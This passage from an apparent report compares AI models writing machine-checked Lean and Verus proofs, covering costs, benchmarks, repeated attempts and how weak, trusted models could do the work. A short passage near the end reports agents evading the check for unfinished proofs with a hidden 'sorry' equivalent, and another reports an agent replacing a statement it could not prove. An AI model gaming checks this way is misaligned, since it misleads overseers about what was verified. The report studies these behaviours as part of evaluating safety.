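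*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (August 2026) goes further and argues that verification has stopped being an extra cost, because AI can produce so much code that developers could not use it without a machine to check it. Kan and colleagues expect wide effects because much existing work on verified software uses Iris, so an agent that can write Iris proofs removes a bottleneck from all of it. Some companies already use agents to write proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes agents that write proofs for the company's cryptographic library, and other people can check these proofs independently.

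The 2026 results largely match the forecast for cases where people have already decided which statements to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software written in Ada/SPARK, estimates that the cost of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40, although some defects survived the proofs. My comparison of xv6 with seL4 gives a similar factor, but it is too rough to support a precise figure. "Hours or days" is accurate for CryptoProver, which received its contracts and plan from people. It isn't yet accurate for a whole operating system, whose verification took two experts more than three months and didn't cover liveness or non-interference.

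Even if proofs took no effort, the rest of the work would limit the savings. Cutting the 11 person-years spent on seL4's proof by a factor of 20 would leave between six and seven months of work, about as much as the seven months its specifications took. Sun and colleagues call writing specifications the last major human task, and hope that AI will help with that too.

The doubts about cheap verification mostly concern this remaining work. Metz notes that software is much messier than mathematics and that training AI to verify it is harder. A specification also covers only what its writers thought to include. Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that verifies its code, and followed up in February 2026 with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. Cryspen accused the firm of bad faith and published a reply about the strengths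 and limits of formal verification. Cheaper proofs would help with such gaps in coverage only if someone first decided what else to prove.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) adds that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for software that is wrong. Its project also shows that agents can reduce the amount of software people have to trust. CryptoProver relies on a verifier called Verus, which uses Z3, a large program that could contain bugs, for much of its reasoning. In the project, agents built verified checkers for the output of programs like Z3, so nobody had to trust Z3 for the code tested. People still had to trust the specifications and the tools that protect those specifications from tampering.

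These costs depend on which model does the work. For large changes to the xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Fable, Anthropic's more capable model, to plan and coordinate, and gave well-defined proof tasks to the less capable Opus and Sonnet. They found the weaker models adequate as long as those models did not have to design the overall plan. Sun and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5. With the contracts, plan and harness in place, Opus 4.8 also completed the proof, but it was slower and more expensive than Fable 5, taking 62.3 hours and $856.55.

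## How do small and specialised provers compare with frontier general models?

Even Opus 4.8, the weaker of the two models that completed the CryptoProver proof, is a large general-purpose model. A much smaller model, or one trained only to write proofs, might do such work just as well. That looked plausible in 2025 because the best open provers were specialised models, but by late 2026 cheap general-purpose models had replaced them for much of their work.

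### How developers trained the 2025 provers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters (7B and 671B for short). General-purpose models of the time struggled to write complete Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, therefore asked DeepSeek's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, for outlines only. It split each theorem into smaller claims, stated them in Lean and left their proofs blank. Lean's placeholder for a missing proof is the word `sorry`. To prove that $n(n+1)$ is always even, an outline might read:

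```
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h1 : n % 2 = 0 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : n % 2 = 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h3 : n % 2 = 0 ∨ n % 2 = 1 := by sorry
  exact h3.elim h1 h2
```

The last line already derives the theorem from the three claims, so only the three gaps remain. A 7B prover tried to fill them. When it filled every gap in the proof of a theorem it could not prove in one go, Ren and colleagues combined the finished proof with DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning. They used hundreds of these examples to start training the new prover.

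The team next used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. In each round, the prover wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, and each candidate scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The team then trained the 7B version on the 671B version's outputs, a method called distillation, and then applied reinforcement learning to it too.

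Kimina-Prover, also from 2025, took the opposite approach. Its developers started with complete formal proofs and had general-purpose models reconstruct the reasoning that might lead to them. Goedel-Prover-V2 followed in August. According to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), its developers generated training problems of increasing difficulty, taught the model to correct proofs using Lean's error messages, and averaged several models together to keep its attempts varied.

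All three provers came in a smaller and a larger version. miniF2F, a common test for them, has 244 test problems, many from school mathematics competitions. The table gives their pass@32 scores, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 attempts is correct.

| Prover | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | 63.1% (7B) | 68.9% (72B) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 75.6% (7B) | 82.4% (671B) |
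| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 84.6% (8B) | 88.1% (32B) |

The larger version did better each time, by about four to seven percentage points. But better training could make up for a large difference in size. Goedel-Prover-V2's 8B version beat DeepSeek's 671B version, which was four months older and more than 80 times larger.

Size mattered more on harder problems. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, DeepSeek's 671B version solved 49 of 658 problems and the 7B version solved 11. Both versions had 1,024 attempts per problem and wrote out their reasoning first. On 15 problems from a difficult American school competition, the 671B version solved six and the 7B version solved one.

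A small prover did much better when a large model planned its proofs. With DeepSeek-V3 writing the outlines and a 7B prover filling in the gaps, the two solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, close to the 671B prover's 91.0%. The team also trained on these problems, so both figures probably overstate how well the systems would do on new ones. Several systems in 2026 divided the work in the same way.

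### Leanstral and the end of the competition benchmarks

Mistral AI released Leanstral, another specialised prover, in 2026. Version 1.5 has 119 billion parameters but uses about 6.5 billion of them for each token (a short piece of text), which makes it cheap to run. It began as a broader model. The model card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, places it in the company's general Mistral Small 4 family and lists image input among its features.

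Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes two kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, the model submits a proof or a disproof, reads Lean's errors and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. In the other, it edits files and runs commands in a repository until a separate program confirms that the model has proved the target theorems.

Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 PutnamBench problems, which cost about $4 each to attempt. Mistral AI estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 580, cost at least $300 per problem. Fifteen months earlier, DeepSeek's largest prover had solved 49. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that several systems had reportedly solved all 672 problems by the end of September 2026, so PutnamBench can no longer distinguish between the best provers. At least one of those systems runs on DeepSeek V4, a general-purpose model.

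Mistral AI also built a more practical test, FLTEval, from changes that people had proposed to a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the March 2026 announcement of the first version, Mistral AI's *Leanstral*, one attempt at the whole test cost $18 and scored 21.9. Three general-purpose Claude models cost far more:

| Model | Cost of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral, first version | $18 | 21.9 |
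| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $549 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,650 | 39.6 |

Leanstral 1.5 raised the single-attempt score to 28.9, still well below Opus 4.6. With eight attempts it scored 43.2, at about a seventh of Opus's cost. Extra attempts are fair for proofs, since Lean can identify a correct proof. But FLTEval also requires new definitions, and Lean cannot determine which of eight is the right one. Mistral AI wrote the test and ran it on its own product. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6.

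### Unfinished proofs from real projects

Proofs in a large project often depend on definitions that exist nowhere else, whereas most competition problems are self-contained. To test provers on such project proofs, Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026) collected 5,663 `sorry`s from 78 public Lean projects in *SorryDB* and ran the provers on 1,000 recent ones. The tasks range from classroom exercises to gaps in research-level formalizations. Some come from a Lean verification of curve25519-dalek, the library that CryptoProver also verified.

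The upper part of the table shows results from 32 separate attempts per task, except for Lean's built-in tactics, which are commands that search for a proof by fixed rules. In the lower part, each model had up to 16 attempts per task and received Lean's error messages after each failure. The last column shows the estimated cost of the whole run divided by the number of tasks solved. The costs for the two specialised provers are upper bounds.

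| Prover | Tasks solved out of 1,000 | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's built-in tactics | 84 | no model cost | – |
| Kimina-Prover 8B | 77 | $482 | $6.26 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 113 | $1,227 | $10.86 |
| GPT 5.2 | 132 | $313 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 154 | $1,101 | $7.15 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 205 | $1,989 | $9.70 |
| *With error feedback* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 271 | $1,891 | $6.98 |
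| Gemini Flash 3 | 279 | $792 | $2.84 |
| Gemini Flash 3 with library search | 303 | $967 | $3.19 |

Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved nine out of ten miniF2F problems, solved about one in nine of these. Kimina-Prover solved fewer than the built-in tactics, which use no AI model. Letson and colleagues suggest that the two provers did poorly because they were trained on competition mathematics, older versions of Lean, and whole theorems instead of gaps inside them.

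In one task, the models had to prove that if a path is continuous from the right and has limits from the left, then the square of its length has the same properties. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote an outline but left every step unproved, marked `sorry`. Gemini Flash 3 with library search relied on a lemma that does not exist. Without library search, the same Gemini model built the proof directly from the project's own definition.

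Feedback from Lean helped more than anything else in the test. Opus 4.5 solved 154 tasks with 32 attempts per task and no feedback, and 271 with 16 attempts per task when it could use Lean's error messages. Letson and colleagues don't report a run with feedback for the specialised provers, although Goedel-Prover-V2's developers had trained it to use error messages. The fair comparison is therefore between runs without feedback, and there Gemini Flash 3 still solved nearly twice as many tasks as Goedel-Prover-V2.

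Even in the blind attempts, GPT 5.2 averaged only about 260 tokens of output per attempt, based on the recorded totals, while Gemini Flash 3 averaged about 20,000. GPT 5.2 could probably have done better if it had been allowed to reason at similar length. Together, all the approaches solved 357 of the 1,000 tasks. Nobody knows how many of the other 643 have a solution, because some of the unfinished statements may be false.

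### 1,325 theorems about short programs

SorryDB used models from around the end of 2025. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested successors to those models in October 2026, this time on programs. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 short programming puzzles in the language Rust. Each comes with a program that solves it and a specification for Verus, the verifier that CryptoProver also used. In earlier tests by the benchmark's creators, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92% of the puzzles, but proved a given program correct for only 14%, with one attempt and no feedback.

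Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers with its own tool, Rust-Prover. The tool translates each program and its specification into Lean, and it turned the 1,007 puzzles into 1,325 theorems. Lean's built-in tactics prove some of the theorems, and an agent then works on the rest one at a time, with up to three hours and 40 official checks for each. Between checks, it can run Lean on scratch copies any number of times. The final check rejects a proof if the agent has changed any character of the theorem or the translated program, or has used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

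One puzzle asks for a program that reverses the digits of a number, and gives 0 if the result is too large to store. The program keeps two numbers, the digits still to be moved, $c$, and the result so far, $r$. Leaving aside the size limit and negative numbers, the specification defines the answer by a function $f$:

$$f(0, r) = r, \qquad f(c, r) = f\big(\lfloor c/10 \rfloor,\; 10r + (c \bmod 10)\big) \text{ for } c > 0.$$

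For 472 this gives $f(472, 0) = f(47, 2) = f(4, 27) = f(0, 274) = 274$. The program's loop does one of these steps on each pass, so $f(c, r)$ never changes while it runs, which is the invariant the proof needs. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean around it in two minutes, and the proof passed on the third official check. Nobody had shown the model the benchmark's own Verus proof, which uses essentially the same invariant.

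Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours, with three agents working at once. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. On the first submission, 71% of the proofs passed the final check, and none needed more than seven submissions.

Opus 5.5 also had feedback, tools and worked examples, so the jump from 14% to 100% doesn't measure progress between models. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 puzzles with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so it may have seen some of them in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, although a model could still have learned a useful invariant from the Verus versions.

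Some of the translated specifications may also be wrong. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007. For 178 of the rest, the team reviewed only a sample of 40. It found no errors in those, but a mistake in any of the other 138 would mean that Opus had proved the wrong theorem.

### Cheaper models on the same theorems

Serbanuta and colleagues then gave nine models ten of the theorems, chosen to span a range of difficulty. Each model ran at five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering, and had up to ten official checks per theorem.

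| Model | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Maximum | Cost per proved theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $3.59–7.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.20–3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.94–2.56 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.44–1.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $2.21–2.99 |
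| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $0.39–0.49 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $1.00–1.32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 8 | $0.17–0.22 |

Haiku is the smallest model in Anthropic's range. Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, so the team did not test it on the hardest theorems at every setting. Haiku 5.5 proved all ten theorems at medium effort and above, for about a tenth of what Fable 5.1 cost at the same setting.

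Ten theorems is a very small sample. A model that could prove only three-quarters of such theorems would still prove all ten about one time in eighteen, since $0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$. The team therefore ran three further tests.

The first test used the 50 theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 the longest to prove. Sonnet 5.5 at low effort proved all of them, 48 on the first check, at a median cost of $2.17, compared with $2.73 for Opus. The agents' instructions had improved in the meantime, so lessons from the Opus run may partly explain Sonnet's results.

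In the second test, GPT-6 Luna tried all 1,325 theorems, and Opus 5.5 tried only those Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146, or 86%, and Opus proved the remaining 179, starting from Luna's failed attempts. The recorded cost was $643, about a third of the original bill, but no cost was recorded for 348 of Luna's 2,198 sessions. The median proof took 32 minutes instead of about three, partly because of interruptions to the run.

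In the third test, Haiku 5.5 attempted the ten theorems that had cost the most in the Luna run, including five that only Opus had proved. Haiku proved all ten at the two highest effort settings. At low effort it gave up on each within about two minutes, so its failures at that setting did not show that it was unable to prove the theorems.

Asymptotic has a commercial interest in showing that its tool makes proofs cheap, but Lean's kernel checked the proofs, so this is more a reason to question the choice of test than to doubt the theorems. The choice matters because the programs are short and other people had already written their specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of the result carries over to customers' code.

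### Cheap provers under a frontier planner

Larger projects also require deciding which lemmas to prove. Numina Fuse, built by Project Numina, is a system in which people and AI agents translate mathematics into Lean together. A frontier model, by default Claude Opus, does the planning, and cheaper models write the proofs, with up to eight working in parallel. The planner cannot write proofs because the system withholds the tools to do so.

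To choose the provers, Asher and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models on 52 lemmas from four finished pieces of textbook mathematics. Each model had one attempt of up to 30 minutes per lemma and could use Lean throughout. Every model solved at least 45 lemmas. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo solved all 52 at eight cents each, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 47 at four cents each, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49 at 53 cents each.

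The test doesn't show that Doubao is better at mathematics. Asher and colleagues point out that one run cannot rank models with scores of 49, 51 and 52, and network failures cost the two DeepSeek models several lemmas. The agents could also have read the original proofs, which were on the same disk. Three to eight of each model's solutions matched the originals exactly, but these were all one to three lines long, so the models could easily have found them independently. Most importantly, people had already arranged the mathematics so that every lemma followed from earlier, proved ones.

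The list contains no specialised prover, even though Project Numina helped to develop one, Kimina-Prover, in 2025. A year later, Numina was choosing among general-purpose models for the same job.

The main project for Fuse was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is that any set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must be fully three-dimensional in a certain technical sense. From May to early September 2026, the team wrote and reviewed most of the definitions and main statements in Fuse, while its agents proved lemmas. But in the final two weeks, one researcher completed the proof outside Fuse by directing many agents at once, running on Claude Opus 5 and the new Claude Fable 5.1.

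Asher and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the pace of human review. They had designed Fuse for agents that often stopped before finishing a long task, with a person checking each step against a written plan. By August the agents could work for much longer, and keeping the plan up to date was slowing them down. In the final two weeks, agents wrote two to five times as many lines a day as a single Fuse session had on another set of problems. The episode is only weak evidence that cheap models couldn't prove the remaining lemmas, because nobody tried them under the new arrangement.

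The frontier model, Fable 5.1, found an error that a better proof-writer alone would not have found. One statement in the project assumed that a bundle of thin tubes exactly fills a flat box, which is impossible. Any theorem with an impossible assumption is true, so an agent could prove it and the kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would be useless. Earlier reviewers had missed the error. After Fable 5.1 found it, the team repaired the statement and proved that its new assumptions could hold. In earlier stages, people had found the wrong statements. One of them came from an agent that had failed to prove the original statement and replaced it with a stronger one that was impossible to prove.

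### Where the capability floor lies

The capability floor for a job is the least capable model that can do it with a given harness and budget. For proving short, well-specified programs with Asymptotic's harness, the floor is between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5. For proving textbook lemmas in a sensible order, it is below every model that Asher and colleagues tested. Proving fixed statements of this size no longer requires the most capable models.

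The minimum capability needed to write proofs depends a good deal on the test. Haiku 4.5 proved nothing for Asymptotic, but it scored almost as well as Sonnet 4.6 on FLTEval, so it can evidently write some Lean. These results give little evidence about how capable a planner must be. Fuse and the xv6 project both used a frontier model for planning, and neither tried a cheaper one, so that minimum has not been measured.

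The studies show only that Haiku 5.5 and Luna are cheap, not that a model weak enough to be trusted can now do the proof search. Serbanuta and colleagues call Luna the weakest of the *frontier* models in their study, and a cheap model from late 2026 can be more capable than an expensive one from a year or two earlier.

Small models may also get much of their skill from larger ones. DeepSeek's 7B prover learned from the outputs of a model almost a hundred times its size, which had itself learned from DeepSeek-V3. Companies often train their small general-purpose models in a similar way, so Haiku 5.5 and Luna may have learned from larger models too. A developer who wants a small, trusted prover might therefore need a frontier model to train it. This is safer than running the frontier model inside the scheme, but it still carries some risk, because Lean can check the proofs in the training data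 but not the written reasoning that goes with them.

The studies also recorded behaviour that calls for caution. In SorryDB, agents got around the check for missing proofs by using a hidden equivalent of `sorry`, until the team blocked it. Asher and colleagues isolated every agent from the rest of the server, partly because a Lean file can run arbitrary code during the build. None of the studies measured dangerous capabilities, so they cannot establish whether the models, including the cheap ones, are safe.

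If weakness is the only criterion, the small specialised provers of 2025 are probably the easiest to trust, but they also did worst on real projects. However, their SorryDB scores come from blind attempts, and Asymptotic's sweep left out Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Leanstral. It is still unknown how much these small provers could prove with a modern harness.

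## Can more attempts and better search make up for a weaker model?

The small provers of 2025 may be the easiest models to trust, but they did badly on real projects when given only a few dozen blind attempts. Users could allow them many more attempts or organise the search better. A kernel can pick out any correct proof automatically, so nobody has to read the failures.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

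Suppose a model proves a certain theorem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a 95% chance of at least one success, $(1-p)^k$ must be at most 0.05, which takes about $3/p$ attempts when $p$ is small. The model needs 299 attempts if $p$ is 1% and about 30,000 if $p$ is 0.01%. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would be useless if someone had to check its proofs by hand, but a kernel can check them automatically, so the model is usable but slow.

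Repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model only if the proof checker is almost perfect. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 0.01% of being correct, and the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts will produce on average one correct proof and ten bad ones that pass. The weaker the model, the more its users depend on the checker, so repeated attempts help much less with specifications and world models, which have no checker this reliable.

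### Why extra attempts help less than the formula suggests

Benchmarks report the average success rate over many theorems, and putting that average into the formula gives a far too optimistic answer. Suppose a model has $p$ = 50% on one theorem and $p$ = 0 on another. After ten attempts at each, it will almost certainly have proved the first but not the second, for a success rate of about 50%. Applying the formula to the average $p$ of 25% predicts 94%.

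GPT-5.4's results on *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of problems in applied mathematics, show a gap of this kind. It solved 2.96% of the problems on the first attempt and 11.70% within 32 attempts. If $p$ were 2.96% for every problem, it would have solved about 62% within 32 attempts. The comparison is rough, because the later attempts were repairs of earlier ones. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a specialised prover that starts afresh on each attempt. It solved 59 PutnamBench problems with 64 attempts per problem and 93 with 2,048, so 32 times as many attempts solved 58% more problems.

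Slow growth like this is what one would expect if difficulty varies widely. If $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the theorems, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts would be

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Cutting failures from 10% to 1% would then mean going from 9 attempts to 99. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in experiments on mathematical problems, where the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts.

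A model's attempts also tend to go wrong in the same way. If a proof needs a lemma the model hasn't learned, its thousandth attempt will probably lack that lemma too. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) observe in *Compile to Compress* that a vast range of failed proofs produces only a small set of error types. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), the 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 made 16 independent attempts at each of 4,028 statements, and its results were still "uniformly low".

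Users can make a prover's attempts less alike by rewording the theorem. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports that two provers did better when their attempts were spread over four rewordings of each theorem than when every attempt used the original wording. But rewording is unlikely to supply an idea that the prover lacks.

Some evidence suggests that a weaker model can match a stronger one by making more attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale, and found that models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. This means that the weaker model needs a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger one's attempts to solve the same share of problems. The models tested were much older than today's, and some curves, including one on miniF2F problems,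 did not fit the general trend well.

Changing how people use a model can help far more than giving it extra attempts. *ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 up to 16 blind attempts at each problem in a subset of PutnamBench, and it solved none. The same model solved 35% of them inside a simple agent that could use tools and read the results, and 71% inside the paper's own search system. The agents also did more computation per problem, so better organisation doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, $p$ depends on the harness as well as the model.

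### Dividing a proof into lemmas

Much of the benefit of a good harness comes from dividing the proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas, and a model has a 50% chance of proving each one. If it writes the whole proof in one pass, it has to get every lemma right at once, and the probability of that is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If the kernel checks each lemma separately, the model can keep its successes and retry only the failures. Each lemma then takes two attempts on average, so the whole proof takes about 40, each much shorter than an attempt at the whole proof.

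Ye and colleagues tested the effect of decomposition on 60 olympiad-level problems. Their system solved 32 on average, but only 11 with the same model and budget when they turned decomposition off.

The calculation assumes that someone has already found 20 suitable lemmas. The kernel can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem, but it cannot find better ones, and if a lemma is false, its $p$ is zero. In CryptoProver, people supplied much of the structure, and in Numina Fuse, a frontier model did the planning.

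A small model can sometimes do the planning. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters to split problems into lemmas, an 8B model to write the lemmas in Lean, and Goedel-Prover-V2 8B to prove them. The prover first had to prove the theorem assuming the lemmas, then prove every lemma it had used.

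They tested this on 85 PutnamBench problems. On its own, the 8B prover solved 23 with 256 attempts per problem. With the decomposition, it solved 48. However, the team had chosen these problems because the 32B version of the same prover had already solved them. So three fairly small models and a lot of computation can recover much of the advantage of a prover four times larger, but this test doesn't show that they can solve anything the larger one can't.

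Better models may also make elaborate decomposition unnecessary. As models improved during 2026, Asher and colleagues removed several of the mechanisms that had kept tasks in Fuse short.

### Searching by steps, whole proofs or repairs

A prover can use tree search, which builds a proof one step at a time and tries several options for each step. In Lean, each step is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. To show that $n(n+1)$ is even, a model might suggest three first steps: induction, a split into even and odd $n$, and a lemma that doesn't exist. Lean rejects the lemma, and each of the other two leaves an unfinished proof with two goals. The program then picks one of these unfinished proofs, gets suggestions for its next step from the model, and repeats this until a proof has no goals left.

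With eight suggestions at each step, a 20-step proof would have about $10^{18}$ possible branches, so the program needs a score to decide which ones to extend. Some systems get this score from a model trained to estimate how close a proof is to completion, and Google's AlphaProof also adapts itself to a hard problem during the search.

Ye and colleagues base their score on what Lean has already accepted. A proved goal scores 1 and an untouched goal scores 0. A goal that has been split into parts scores the average of those parts, and if there are several ways to split it, the highest average counts. A theorem with three lemmas proved and a fourth untouched scores 0.75. This can be misleading, because the fourth lemma may contain all the difficulty.

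Whole-proof sampling is simpler. The model writes a complete proof from scratch on each attempt, and Lean accepts or rejects it. The attempts can all run at once, and an early mistake in one doesn't affect the others. But a proof with one wrong step in twenty counts as a failure, and the next attempt can't build on the nineteen correct steps.

In repair, the model gets its failed proof back with Lean's error messages and tries to fix it. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared repair with independent attempts for 14 models, allowing up to 32 attempts either way. It used 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas from real Lean projects.

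On average, repair solved 7.7 percentage points more of the miniF2F problems than independent attempts did, but 1.4 points fewer of the miniCTX problems, for an overall gain of 3.1 points. Klingner and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that repair "consistently outperforms" independent attempts. On miniCTX, repair raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 22 points and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 24. Each model had only one repair run per problem, and one problem is worth two points.

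A fault in the experiment probably also inflated the gain from repair. The two Goedel provers solved no more problems with 32 independent attempts than with one. Klingner and colleagues suspect that the randomness setting did not take effect, so the provers may have written nearly the same proof each time. Without these two models, the overall gain falls to about two points.

### Choosing which failed proof to repair

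Repair can fail because the model starts from a bad proof or makes a good one worse. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and tried to repair each of them five times. Some led to a correct proof within a few rounds, while others rarely led to one within 32 rounds.

Liu and colleagues designed a search around this finding. The general-purpose model GPT-5-mini and the specialised model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B each write a proof. If both fail, GPT-5-mini picks the more promising proof and repairs it using Lean's error messages. After each repair, it keeps the better of the old and new versions. If several repairs in a row bring no improvement, both models start over.

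Combining the two models with repair solved 12.8 percentage points more theorems from seven real Lean projects than the average of the two models working alone with 32 attempts each, and it used 21.9% fewer model calls. The models complement each other because the general-purpose one makes better use of the project's definitions and the specialised one makes fewer mistakes in Lean. Pooling their attempts beat either model alone even without repair.

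The judge rejected about half of the repairs even in runs that eventually succeeded, which suggests that repairs often make a proof worse. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the judge with random choices, the success rate fell only from 59.3% to 57.2%, so most of the benefit must have come from other parts of the system.

### Deciding when to give up

After 300 failures, nobody can tell whether a theorem has $p$ = 0.1% or $p$ = 0. In the first case more attempts will probably succeed, and in the second they are wasted. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to make this decision. It estimates the chance $\hat q$ that the next attempt will succeed from the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are to one another, and how varied their error messages are. The system makes another attempt only if

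$$\hat q - \lambda \hat c > 0,$$

where $\hat c$ is the estimated cost of the attempt and $\lambda$ sets how much the user cares about cost. Otherwise it discards the current set of lemmas and asks for a new one.

On 43 test problems, this cut the computation needed for a given success rate by an average of 28.9%, compared with allowing a fixed number of attempts. A version given the true value of $p$ for each lemma cut it by 62.0%. Even perfect information about difficulty would therefore reduce the computation by less than a factor of three, which is useful but far too little to help with a theorem that needs a million times more attempts.

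### The capability floor in MerLean-Prover

Decomposition, repair and replanning all depend on a model's judgment, so a model can be too weak to benefit from them. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) describes a harness in which one model fills every role. The planner divides the theorem into lemmas, and the prover writes the Lean code. The checker judges whether a lemma is true, whether to split it further, and whether the Lean version still has the intended meaning. If a check fails, the planner revises the plan.

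In one proof, the plan grew from six statements to 32. The checker rejected a lemma that the planner had stated too weakly, and later found that another was false because it lacked an assumption. Without these checks, the prover could have used its whole budget on an unprovable lemma.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the harness proved 10 of 23 graduate-level theorems. Li and colleagues then tried two smaller models on four of those ten:

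| Theorem | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruijn–Erdős | 11 min, $10.05 | 17 min, $3.37 | 29 min, $2.25 |
| Jordan derangement | 16 min, $13.53 | 1 h, $12.00 | 4 h 34 min, $26.24 |
| Colourful Carathéodory | 1 h 52 min, $127.28 | 5 h 9 min, $32.33 | not proved in 12 h |
| Banach–Stone | 3 h 41 min, $220.50 | 11 h, $111.89 | not proved in 12 h |

Sonnet made up for its lower capability by taking more time, and still cost less than Opus. Haiku 4.5, which had proved none of Asymptotic's theorems about short programs, proved the two easier theorems here. On the Jordan theorem, its plan had nine statements, compared with three in Opus's, and the extra work made Haiku more expensive than Opus despite its much lower price per token.

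Li and colleagues call this limit a "model-capability floor" and write that the harness loses much of its advantage if a model is too weak at planning, proving or checking. But the experiment used only four theorems, and Haiku might have finished the other two with more time. The experiment also can't show which job was too hard for Haiku, because Haiku did all of them. A test with Opus as planner and Haiku as prover would have separated these explanations.

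ProofEvolve offers another sign that a model needs some minimum capability before a larger budget helps. Ye and colleagues ran it with open models in eight configurations and increased the budget. In seven of them, the system found more steps that Lean accepted. In the eighth, which used gpt-oss-120b set to low reasoning effort, the number stayed flat.

### When computation can replace capability

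More attempts can make up for a weaker model if the model has a small but real chance of proving each lemma and someone has supplied a workable set of lemmas. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of a proof is the cost of an attempt divided by $p$. Suppose a trusted model has failed on 500 lemmas in a large verification project. If an attempt costs one cent and $p$ is 0.01% for each lemma, the expected cost is $100 per lemma, or $50,000 for all 500. A safety project could easily afford this, even if a frontier model would do the same work for much less. But if $p$ is one in a billion, the total rises to $5 billion.

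More computation doesn't help if the model never produces the idea a proof needs, or if the plan contains a false lemma that nobody notices. It also can't make up for poor judgment about whether a statement means what people intended, and the kernel can't check that.

Search also makes it harder to judge whether a model is safe to trust. A model that looks harmless in a few unguided attempts may be much more capable with tens of thousands of attempts, a planner and a reliable checker. Developers who want to rely on a weak model should therefore test it for dangerous capabilities using the same kind of search and a similar number of attempts.

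## Can reusable verified libraries bring hard proofs within a weaker model's reach?

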